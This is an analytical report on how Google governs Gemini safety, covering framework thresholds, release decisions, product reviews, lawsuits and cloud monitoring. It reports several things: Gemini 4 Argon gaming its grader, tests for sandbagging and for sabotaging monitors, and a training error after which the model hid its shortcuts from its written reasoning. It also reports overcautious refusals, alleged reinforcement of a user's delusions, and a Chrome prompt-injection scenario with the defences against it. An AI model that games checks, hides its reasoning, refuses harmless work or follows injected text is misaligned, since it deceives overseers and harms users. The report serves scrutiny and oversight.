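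Google described how it treated the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in answers to a survey that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, and its index grades AI companies on safety. Google told the Institute that, for the purposes of the framework, Gemini 3.0 Pro was still its last "new" flagship model. It thus regarded 3.1 Pro as a later version of a model it had already assessed.

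Google still had outsiders test 3.1 Pro before release, in all the framework's areas. It had published a full framework report for 3.0 Pro, but for 3.1 Pro it published a summary in the model card. The summary did not mention the very minor changes Google made to the model between testing and release. Google pointed out that its full reports do include such details.

Small changes of this kind are probably harmless, but the case shows that the label "new" affects how much the public learns. Google doesn't use the label consistently. Elsewhere in the same survey, Google referred readers to the 3.1 Pro model card for the tests on its "last release of a new model".

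The survey also reports that the outside testers used 3.1 Pro without the filters that normally screen requests and answers in their field. They did not get a "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, although OpenAI reported giving its testers one. A model that refuses to answer reveals less about what it knows, so Google's testers may have seen somewhat less of the model's full ability.

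Google pays its testers but told the Institute that payment never depends on their conclusions. It also checks them for commercial and other ties to the company. It did not record their prompts or the model's replies, which protects their methods. But the model card gives their findings only in summaries that Google writes, and Google has the final say on the content.

### Three clauses that leave room for judgement

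Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. To allow this, the governance function must find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. If Google assumes that the model has reached a CCL, it also needs a safety case.

Low-risk releases are a sensible way to get a model to the people who are supposed to find its flaws. Google describes these releases as small, private and restricted to particular groups or organisations. The definition is weak because it sets no maximum number of users, so a release to a single organisation could reach thousands of staff.

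Version 3.0 had no such exemption. Version 2.0 was looser than either because it required a safety case review only before general availability, meaning a public release without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how.

When Google estimates the residual risk of misuse, it may consider the models other companies have already released. If a rival's public model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

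The argument has some force, because an attacker who can already get help elsewhere gains little from a second source, and withholding Gemini would deprive legitimate users without protecting anybody. But every company can reason this way about the others. The least careful developer then sets the standard, and none of the others has to consider the combined effect of several dangerous models on the market. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a similar objection to the whole industry's frameworks, warning of a collective race to the bottom.

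Anthropic has a comparable rule, but according to the Institute, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the company's decision to proceed. Google's framework requires no extra approval in this situation. Its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards against AI research and misalignment risks does not include the comparison, although competitors' practices can still influence how much security Google considers adequate for the model weights.

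Google requires the deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases. A model could in principle reach the critical capability level for biological weapons and remain in use inside Google without them. Google believes that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger from its own staff. Security measures for the model's weights apply whether or not the company releases it.

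Google is a very large employer, and an outsider who takes over an employee's account has not been through the background check, so this position is less reasonable than it would be for an ordinary office. The framework doesn't discuss account takeovers when it explains why no further misuse safeguards are necessary, although Google's general security measures presumably cover them.

Google pays more attention to internal use when the danger comes from the model itself. Once a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, Google must review any high-risk internal deployment before it begins. The framework's examples of high-risk use are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Version 3.0 referred to "large scale" rather than high-risk internal deployment. The new wording covers small but sensitive projects that the old wording might have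 missed, but it may no longer cover widespread routine use.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Google's own rate of progress

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, according to a 30 September report (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). On 13 October, the lab's chief announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

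The trusted-tester exemption is hard to apply to an early release of this kind. The release goes to a limited group, but that group wants the model because it is good at finding weaknesses in software, so the release's small scale is a poor guide to the risk if access leaked.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, describes Google's safety work on the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a fuller account. It follows the framework area by area and includes independent outside testing for all three kinds of misuse. In the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which could keep it below an alert threshold even if it had the ability that the threshold is meant to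 detect.

Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it tried to game the system that graded its answers. These results are relevant to the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade oversight. However, they are evidence of how Argon tends to behave, not of whether it could evade oversight if it tried.

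Google also disclosed a mistake in a training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad behaviour. In this run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The model also discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, which misleadingly looked like an improvement.

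The penalty had apparently taught the model to omit some of what it was doing from its reasoning. Google cited this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. This matters for approval because the framework's example of an extra safeguard for risky internal use is monitoring the model's reasoning, which is much less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out.

Google used data about itself to make the judgement on AI research. The relevant CCL requires that AI has been used to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster as a result. Google concluded that its research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, but that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

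Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

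That explanation is plausible, and a jump caused by extra chips would not count towards the threshold. But it is hard to check, because computing power, investment and help from AI have all been growing together, and only Google has the data to separate their effects. Google also has some interest in the answer, because it would have to strengthen its security and produce a safety case if it decided that AI was responsible.

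A steady trend is also inconclusive. If research gets harder as models improve, AI could be contributing a great deal just by keeping progress at its old rate. Google would then see no acceleration and the CCL would not apply, even though the lab had come to depend on AI.

In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The October finding could still be right, because the lab had released newer models by then and a major factor need not amount to a substantial acceleration. But his claim is a good reason for Google to repeat the assessment soon and publish the figures behind it.

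### Who decides

The framework's language about decision-makers has become vaguer since early 2025.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response plan after an alert | Corporate governance bodies, with three councils named as examples | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who approves release of a model at a CCL | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
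| Putting development on hold | Mentioned as a possibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section on governance | Short, with named councils | None | One paragraph, no named bodies |

Version 2.0 of the framework named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also to periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework. Google still did not specify which body would approve the release itself.

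In the three-sentence governance paragraph of version 3.1, Google describes its internal structure as comprehensive, with clearly defined responsibilities at every level, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating concerns. Google does not say there who holds any of these responsibilities.

Google may have made the change for a harmless reason. It reorganises often, and a general phrase stays accurate when a council is renamed. At least one of the councils may well still be active. Google DeepMind's undated page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal group that evaluates the lab's research and projects. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. King also co-wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn,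 King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0 of the framework.

The Launch Review forum is the best candidate for the "appropriate governance function", because Google has said that the forum approves model releases. But Google has not explicitly said that the two are the same. The forum could make the framework's risk decision itself or rely on a decision by the Responsibility and Safety Council or another body. The progress report does not describe the forum's members, how they reach a decision or who may overrule them.

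The AGI Futures Council is more senior than the forum, but it only advises. Its subjects include safety and security priorities, so it could influence the rules the forum applies.

### Who could stop a release

The Future of Life Institute raised this issue in its July 2026 index. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Google DeepMind came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, with a C overall, a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability.

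The Institute found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It urged Google to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. Its review of the framework found no named decision-maker, no board risk committee, and no internal or external audit.

This criticism is about what Google has disclosed, so someone at Google may still have the power to stop a release. The progress report fills part of the gap, since a forum that approves releases can presumably withhold approval. But the report does not show that the forum is independent. The forum belongs to the lab that built the model, and the head of that lab reports to Pichai, who wrote in August that the company had to accelerate its AI work.

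Google's rivals are more specific about who approves a release, though their processes are not always more independent. According to the Institute, Anthropic has a named Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions, but its chief executive has the final word on whether the risk assessment is adequate. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves its releases. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, but a board committee may reverse their decision. Of these three companies, only OpenAI clearly states that a body outside management can overrule executives on an ordinary release.

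In its survey answers, Google told the Institute that it has fully implemented all the policies, processes and technical safeguards that the framework requires for the risks it has detected. Under the framework, Google cannot release a model at a CCL or TCL to the public until the governance function has accepted the risk. If Google follows its own rules, a person or group must approve each such release and can refuse it. Outsiders cannot check without an audit whether the safeguards are in place or whether Google follows the release rule.

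The Institute's reviewers also accused Google of effectively voiding earlier commitments to pause. The evidence is mixed. Google did remove a passage from version 2.0 about putting deployment or further development on hold when available safeguards might not be enough. But that passage was a weak commitment, since it said only that a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Google still bans releasing a model before the governance function accepts its risk, and the ban, which used to cover only general availability, now also covers other kinds of external release.

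Version 3.1 of the framework relaxes the requirements for development even more. It does not require deployment safeguards while Google is still developing a model, and it no longer mentions stopping development if those safeguards prove inadequate. Once a model has reached a threshold, the only remaining condition on further development is security for the weights. Google can meet that condition by reaching the recommended security level, judging its existing security adequate, or deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

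## How consumer products adapt and check the model

Google can release a Gemini model once the lab's Launch Review forum has approved it, but the public mostly uses Gemini models through Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. The team behind each service builds software around the model, and Google reviews the resulting product separately.

### What a product team adds

A product team starts by choosing a model. Larger models usually reason better but cost more and answer more slowly, which is presumably why Search reserves Neon for subscribers. The choice can also affect safety, since a smaller model may be worse at following instructions or noticing that a user is in distress.

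The team then writes system instructions, which the software sends to the model along with each request. Users don't normally see them. The team might instruct the model to keep answers short or to avoid a subject. Some instructions apply only in particular circumstances, such as guidance on medical advice that is added when a question concerns health. The team can change instructions quickly, without retraining the model, but the model can misread them or apply them where they don't belong.

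Many services also ground their answers in search results. The software runs a search, passes the results to the model and asks for a reply based on them. Google does this for questions that need fresh or authoritative information, which a model may lack because its training data has a cutoff date. The answer then depends on the quality of the pages as well as on the model.

Safety filters then screen requests and replies, though a filter that looks at single messages may miss a conversation that becomes dangerous gradually.

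The team also decides which tools the model can use. A model with a browser or access to someone's email can act by itself instead of only producing an answer for a person to act on, so a mistake may cost money or expose private information before anyone notices.

Finally, the team decides who gets the service and when. Google applies stricter protections to users under 18. It also expands products across the world in stages to leave time for safety work on different languages and regions, since a filter that works well in English may miss the same threat in Tamil.

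### How Google reviews applications

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) sets out different requirements for models and applications. Requirements for a model cover its training data, performance, compliance with Google's policies and documentation of how Google trained it. Requirements for an application depend on the type of product, its intended users, its planned abilities and its kind of output. For example, an application that generates images or video must include a reliable way to show where they came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark. An application open to children may also need parental supervision and age-appropriate content.

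Google's 2026 report describes three routes for reviewing applications. The first is launch infrastructure, which appears to be internal software for managing launches, running safety tests and tracking whether teams have made the requested fixes. The second is centralised risk reviews by experts, who presumably work outside the product team. The third is "various application-focused launch review forums". Google doesn't name these forums or explain how it divides products between them.

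Google states that a single forum approves the release of its models, but for applications it states only that it reviews them. Its 2025 report is a little clearer about applications, saying that executives with expertise in responsible AI study the test results, safeguards and risks "before making a launch decision". Outsiders still can't tell who made that decision for a particular feature in Search or Chrome.

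It makes sense for Google to spread this work out. The company launches far more features than models, and people who know children's products can judge one better than a general committee could. But each forum may see only its own part of the company. If two teams give the same model different tools, nobody is certain to compare the results unless the central experts do.

A model can pass its review and still fail in a product for two main reasons. Reviewers can't test instructions that a product team hasn't written yet, or web pages that Search will retrieve next month. The Frontier Safety Framework also covers only severe harm, and Google's two very public product failures in 2024 were far less serious than that.

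### The image generator in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google enabled the Gemini app to generate pictures of people, then switched the feature off about three weeks later. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope had received images of women or people of colour, and that the app sometimes declined to depict white people.

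Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He stressed that the app was a separate product from Google's underlying models. The image feature used Imagen 2, an image model, and Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The feature had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

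Accounts of the exact mechanism differ. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes the problem to changes in the prompt, which would mean Google altered the request and left the image model alone. Albergotti blamed both fine-tuning, which does change a model, and the software guardrails on top of it. The prompt explanation fits the historical pictures best, but it explains less well why the feature grew more cautious over time. All three accounts attribute the fault to what Google had added for the app, not to Imagen 2's basic ability to draw.

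Raghavan, the executive who apologised for Gemini's image generation, did not run Google DeepMind, and the Gemini app had not yet moved there. He ran Search, Assistant, advertising and maps, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation 'wrong'*.

SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the feature had passed several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. Historical figures are an obvious thing to ask an image generator for, and a modest set of such requests would probably have exposed the problem, even though no company can test every request.

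Pichai promised employees that Google would make structural changes, issue new product guidelines, improve its launch processes and do more adversarial testing. In his April 2024 memo, he reported that teams were standardising the launch requirements for AI features and spending more on tests for vulnerabilities. The common requirements were a direct response to the weakness in review. The structural changes are harder to connect with the failure, because a team inside the lab could have written the same clumsy instruction.

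Albergotti also described a text answer in which Gemini treated Elon Musk's influence on society as comparable to Adolf Hitler's. An instruction about the variety of people in pictures can't explain that answer. Pichai's memo covered both the image and text failures, but Raghavan's explanation dealt only with images, so it is unclear which layer produced the bad text.

### AI Overviews in May 2024

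In his February apology, Raghavan advised people to rely on Google Search for current events and contested subjects, because separate systems there find high-quality information. In May, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within days, users were sharing summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Search, gave the company's account at the end of that month in a blog post, *AI Overviews: About last week*. A customised Gemini model wrote the summaries from pages that Google's ranking systems supplied. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the system summarised the satire. The advice about glue came from a sarcastic comment on a discussion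 forum.

The main failure was therefore in grounding, which was the Search team's responsibility. The ranking systems had selected poor material, and the software had shown a summary for a question that didn't need one. The model also failed to recognise a joke, but a literal-minded reader would have made the same mistake with those pages. Grounding normally reduces a model's errors, but in these cases it introduced them, and their placement at the top of Google's results page made them seem authoritative.

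Google kept the feature and changed the software around the model. According to Reid, it improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people, and added restrictions on when summaries appear, with particular care over news and health. The Search team could make these changes without waiting for a new version of Gemini.

Reid said that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch, including on a share of real search traffic, but that nothing quite matches having millions of people use it. Her point is fair for strange questions, many of which people asked only in the hope of a silly answer. It also means that the public found faults that the launch review had missed.

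### Agents in Chrome

By 2026 Google was letting Gemini act as an agent on websites in Chrome. If someone asks it to find a cheap hotel, one of the pages it visits may contain a prompt injection, hidden text instructing it to send the user's details elsewhere. A prompt injection may make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it could do more harm through a browser agent, which may be logged in to the user's accounts.

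Google describes several safeguards in its 2026 report:

- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action that the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't match what the user wanted.
- Agent Origin Sets restrict the agent to data related to the task.
- A classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injections.
- The user must confirm payments, purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords or other credentials.
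- Automated systems attack the agent with variations on attacks that security researchers have written.

In the hotel example, the classifier should catch the hidden text. If it doesn't, the critic should flag sending the details as unrelated to booking a room, and the limits on data may keep the agent from reaching the attacker's site. These checks work in different ways, so an attack that defeats one may not defeat the next. User confirmation is probably the weakest check in daily use, because people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Google's report includes no figures on how often attacks get through.

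Google could identify some of this danger when reviewing the model, since its tests of Gemini 3 covered prompt injections. But such tests measure only how often the model is fooled, while the damage depends on what the product then allows the model to do. The restrictions on data and payments are part of Chrome, so Google can assess them only by reviewing Chrome itself.

### Personal Intelligence

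Personal Intelligence lets Gemini tailor its answers using data from sources the user connects. It works in the Gemini app and Search's AI Mode, so Google DeepMind and Search both need to run it safely. Users choose whether to connect a source. They can also hold a conversation without personalisation and have their activity deleted automatically.

These controls deal mainly with privacy and do less to shape how the model behaves once it knows a great deal about someone. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce could give more thoughtful advice, or it could bring up the divorce in ways that deepen the user's distress. Reviewers who test the model with invented, isolated questions are unlikely to see either effect.

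Google formed a Novel AI Testing team to evaluate systems such as advanced agents and Personal Intelligence. The team built tests that account for a user's context. Google also built a closed sandbox that imitates the web, where agents can face realistic attacks without putting real sites at risk.

But some of this work was unfinished when Google described it in February 2026. The company was still setting up agents to monitor another agent's conduct during a test, and was "developing the capability" to study how agents perform in long interactions that draw on personal data. The same report presents the Chrome agent and Personal Intelligence as recent launches. Google had tested both products, but it launched them before it had finished developing its methods for testing agentic abilities and the use of personal data together.

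Users of Google's email, chat and video services have also sued the company, accusing it of secretly tracking their communications through Gemini. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed the proposed class action because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google had accessed or what harm might follow. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint and did not decide whether Google's controls are adequate.

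### Lawsuits over harm to users

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as shopping and travel planning, according to Fortune (2026). He killed himself on 2 October. His father sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability. The suit appears to be the first wrongful-death case over Gemini.

*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the family's account of Gavalas's death. He spoke to a voice version of Gemini as if it were his wife and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse. He went armed to the area around Miami's airport to find a humanoid robot, and died a few days later. The family's lawyers attribute this to Google's design rather than a malfunction, alleging that Google built Gemini to stay in character and to hold users' attention through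 emotional dependence.

The Decoder reported that the escalation began after Gavalas turned on Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, and upgraded to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, with a feature that responds to emotion in a user's voice. *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue. If this is right, several changes reached one user at about the same time, and separate tests of the model, voice and memory could have missed their combined effect over weeks of conversation.

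Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models "are not perfect". Google's reply and the family's account can both be true, since a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline and then continue the conversation that prompted the referral. Edelson said it was unclear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming exchanges.

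By 2025 the Gemini app belonged to Google DeepMind, so in this case it owned both the model and the product. This combined ownership did not prevent the harm that the family alleges.

In April 2026, Google announced changes to Gemini in *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026). When a conversation suggested a risk of suicide, the app's interface would offer a one-touch connection to a crisis hotline and keep it visible for the rest of the conversation. Google had also changed the model's behaviour by training it not to reinforce false beliefs. This training addresses what the Gavalas family described more directly, because a hotline button does little for someone who thinks the delusion is real.

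Bell and Richardson also listed existing protections for minors, which are meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion, claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy. The Gavalas case concerns similar behaviours, but Gavalas was an adult. Adults may reasonably want a chatbot to play a character, so Google has some reason to apply different rules to them, although age is a crude guide to who is vulnerable.

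Google did not mention the lawsuit in its announcement, which came about a month after the family sued. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who thought companies could have anticipated some of these harms and often fail to consult people who study such harms. Google says it developed the crisis feature with clinical experts.

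A second case concerns Search. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google, saying she had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI on a school-issued Chromebook, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reported that it is the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI features on Chromebooks. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported that the suit has since moved from state to federal court.

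The parents' lawyers give the fullest account in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which calls the girl Emma. They say she never looked for a chatbot, and that AI Mode appeared one day during an ordinary search. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. They allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress, and that Google's software alerted neither her school nor her parents. Her parents intervened after a warning from a former school counsellor, who was still receiving alerts from another company's monitoring software.

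The lawyers blame the model as well as the product. Emma's heavy use began in December 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Flash. KORA, a non-profit research initiative, gave that model failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handles young people's mental health and passing marks on only three. These results are evidence about the model, but it is unclear from the lawyers' summary whether KORA tested Flash alone or with the safeguards that Search adds. The lawyers also make the much more serious claim that Pichai and Brin knew of the danger and rushed the release, but they offer no document in the summary to support it.

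If the lawyers' account is accurate, responsibility was spread across Google. Google DeepMind built the model, Search put it into AI Mode, and other teams were responsible for the laptop and the school accounts. Each team could have met its own requirements without anyone checking what a lonely child would experience when using these products together. The lawyers also allege that Google gives people with personal accounts full records of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts.

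In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute added companies' responses to such incidents to its safety index. It gave Google DeepMind a C for current harms, the same as OpenAI and below Anthropic's B-. The grade also covers privacy, watermarks and military use, so it is only a rough guide to how well Google protects vulnerable users.

### How feedback returns to the lab

After a launch, Google looks for improvements by reviewing user comments, usage logs, social media and reports from trusted partners. A product team can fix some problems in its own service by rewriting an instruction or adjusting a filter, as Search did with AI Overviews. If the fault is in the model, Google DeepMind has to correct it through further training, which usually takes longer.

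For the Gemini app, Google DeepMind can both add a temporary instruction immediately and include better examples in the next round of post-training. Feedback from Search still has to reach the lab from another part of Google.

Running the app may help the lab less with the kind of harm described in the lawsuits. People complain when a chatbot is useless, but someone who believes that Gemini is his wife is unlikely to report it for agreeing with him. Training on users' approval could make the problem worse by rewarding answers that please them. Google has to search its logs for these cases or ask specialists to study long conversations. Some of the lab's specialists in the psychological effects of chatbots were on the team that Google planned to move to global affairs in September 2026.

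The arrangement also makes review less independent. When the app belonged to another division, its managers could in principle refuse a model they thought unsuitable, and the lab could object to how they used it. Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for the model, the app and the lab whose forum approves model releases. He has strong reasons to avoid a scandal, but he also has to keep the app competitive, and a new model can reach the app's users without any other division's approval.

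Some checks remain outside the lab. Google has had the Gemini app certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, although the certificate covers Google's procedures and not the merits of a particular launch. Trust and Safety also works across the whole company, and its leader, Richardson, was one of the two executives who announced the mental health changes. The central expert reviews may be the strongest check, because they apply before launch. Google has not said whether those experts can stop a release that the head of the lab wants.

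## How Google Cloud sells the model to businesses

A business that buys Gemini from Google Cloud takes on much of the work that a product team does for Search or Chrome. A contract divides the other duties between the business and Google.

Google publishes its standard contract, so outsiders can study this boundary more easily than the ones between Google's own teams. Some customers sign separate agreements, which are private and may give them better terms.

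### What a business buys

The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform gives a company's software access to Gemini through an API. The company can adapt a model with its own data, connect the model to Google Search and build agents that work inside its systems. A company that needs steady capacity can pay for Provisioned Throughput, which gives its requests priority. In its service terms of July 2026, Google Cloud promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to prioritize these requests, so speed is not guaranteed.

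The Gemini Enterprise app is closer to a finished product. Employees use it to find, create and run agents. As Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery*, a company can send its prompts, the model's responses and audit records to Google's data warehouse for analysis. The app also offers a few Google products, such as Flow, that fall under Google's general Terms of Service rather than the cloud contract. An employee can therefore move between products with different terms without leaving the app, though administrators can switch the extra products off.

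Technical support costs extra, and some levels have a minimum recurring fee. Google supports its own platform, but customers have to support whatever they build on it.

Businesses in regulated industries also pay for evidence that Google handles data properly. Some of Google's cloud services are authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud computing. Customers can choose the region where Google stores their data and, for certain services, where it runs the model. But an authorisation covers only Google's part of the system, and the customer has to meet the remaining requirements itself. Google also restricts what customers may do with Gemini. Even a hospital that has signed the agreement Google requires for American patient data may not use Gemini for diagnosis, because Google bans clinical uses of its generative AI services.

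Businesses also want to know how long a model will stay available, since a new version may behave differently in software they have already tested. In its Terms of Service, Google Cloud (2025) promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or changes an API in a way that breaks customers' software. It doesn't have to give this notice if it replaces the service with a "materially similar" one, or if keeping the service would be a substantial economic or technical burden.

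A newer Gemini model might well count as materially similar to an older one, even if it answers some questions differently. This clause therefore protects access to Gemini better than access to a particular version, and a company that depends on one version would need to check its retirement date separately. For Provisioned Throughput, Google can withdraw a model with six months' notice, or without notice if it offers a similar replacement. Google can also end the whole cloud agreement for its own convenience with 30 days' notice.

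Google promises much less for previews. It may change or withdraw one without warning, and its usual commitments on data processing don't apply unless it says otherwise. It advises customers not to put personal data into previews. A company that wants the newest Gemini model on the day it launches may have to accept these conditions until Google makes the model generally available.

### Buying through AI Studio instead

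A company can also use Gemini through the lab's AI Studio, where Google's promises to customers differ from those on the Agent Platform. The software company IntuitionLabs describes AI Studio as the self-serve route and the Agent Platform as the route for businesses that want a contract and an account team.

The biggest difference concerns free use. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* told developers not to submit confidential or personal information to its unpaid services, because human reviewers might see and annotate it. Google would first disconnect the material from the developer's account, but this would do little to protect a customer whose name and address appeared in a prompt.

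On the Agent Platform, Google promises not to train on customers' data without permission, including in previews, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

Companies can easily miss this difference. An engineer might test an idea with real customer emails in the free version of AI Studio, and the company might then build the finished product on the Agent Platform. Its lawyers would have approved the Agent Platform without knowing about the test in AI Studio. The warning about unpaid use doesn't apply if the company pays for the API in AI Studio, but some differences between the two contracts remain.

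### Which filters customers can change

By default, a business gets the refusals that Gemini learned in post-training and a set of filters that it can't turn off. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists child sexual abuse material and copied passages of copyrighted text as the filters' targets. A Google Cloud post from before the platform changed its name also lists personally identifiable information.

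Customers can adjust a second set of filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. These filters score text on how likely it is to fall into one of these categories and how severe it is. An insult, for example, may almost certainly be harassment but fairly mild. Customers choose the score at which a filter blocks text. In the older post, Google Cloud describes these filters as off by default.

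This default suits some customers. A law firm may need Gemini to summarise abusive messages in a harassment case, and a strict filter would prevent that. The default is riskier for a small company that assumes Google has already switched on all the sensible safeguards.

If a customer leaves the adjustable filters off, protection against hateful or dangerous answers comes mainly from the lab's post-training and the customer's instructions to the model. Google makes the customer solely responsible for using, changing or not using the filters.

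### How Google looks for abuse

Google also monitors how businesses use the models, and its rules depend on the model and the contract. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* contains the rules as of November 2026.

| Model | What Google may log | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Gemini models | Prompts, after an automated classifier detects something suspicious | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff |
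| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, for flagged prompts from customers on the standard terms |
| Claude and GPT models that Google designates "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff; Anthropic also receives data from some Claude models |

For most Gemini models, Google uses an automated classifier to detect signs that a customer is breaking its policies. If the classifier flags something that needs investigation, Google may save the prompts, have an employee read them and ask the customer for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who doesn't fix the problem. Google is not allowed to use the saved prompts for training.

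Customers who have signed a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt from this logging by default. Google presumably knows these customers better than it knows those who clicked to accept the standard terms, and many large companies would refuse to let a supplier read their prompts. But an employee of a reputable company or an intruder with a stolen password can still misuse Gemini. The exemption seems to apply only to logging, so the classifier may still flag misuse, but Google would have less evidence when investigating it.

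The rules have become stricter for everyone else. In July 2025 Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, compared with 90 now. That September, it exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others apply for an exemption by form. According to Google Cloud, customers could still request an exemption in August 2026, but the November rules no longer mention this option for Google's own models.

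Google applies special rules, including closer monitoring, to what its contract calls "Google Frontier Models". In November this label covered only the Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon, far less than the term usually means. This version presumably refuses fewer requests about hacking so that security specialists can use it. Google may log all use of it, break the text into anonymised fragments and look for suspicious patterns, but Google staff may not read the logs of customers with a master agreement.

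The designated Claude and GPT models get the heaviest monitoring. They include every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra and GPT Sol. Customers must accept an extra safety agreement before using them. Some customers can avoid the logging, but only if the model's developer approves.

Google Cloud therefore monitors its rivals' most capable models more closely than most of its own, probably because the rivals insisted. Anthropic, for example, requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Google to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Customers who want as little monitoring as possible have a reason to choose Gemini, including some whom Google would most want to monitor.

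### What businesses may not do

Google's Prohibited Use Policy applies to businesses as well as to the public. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the policy bans fraud, violent extremism, harassment and attempts to bypass safety systems. Customers may not pass off AI-generated material as purely human work to deceive people. They also need human oversight for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those affecting someone's rights at work or in healthcare. Google can make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes.

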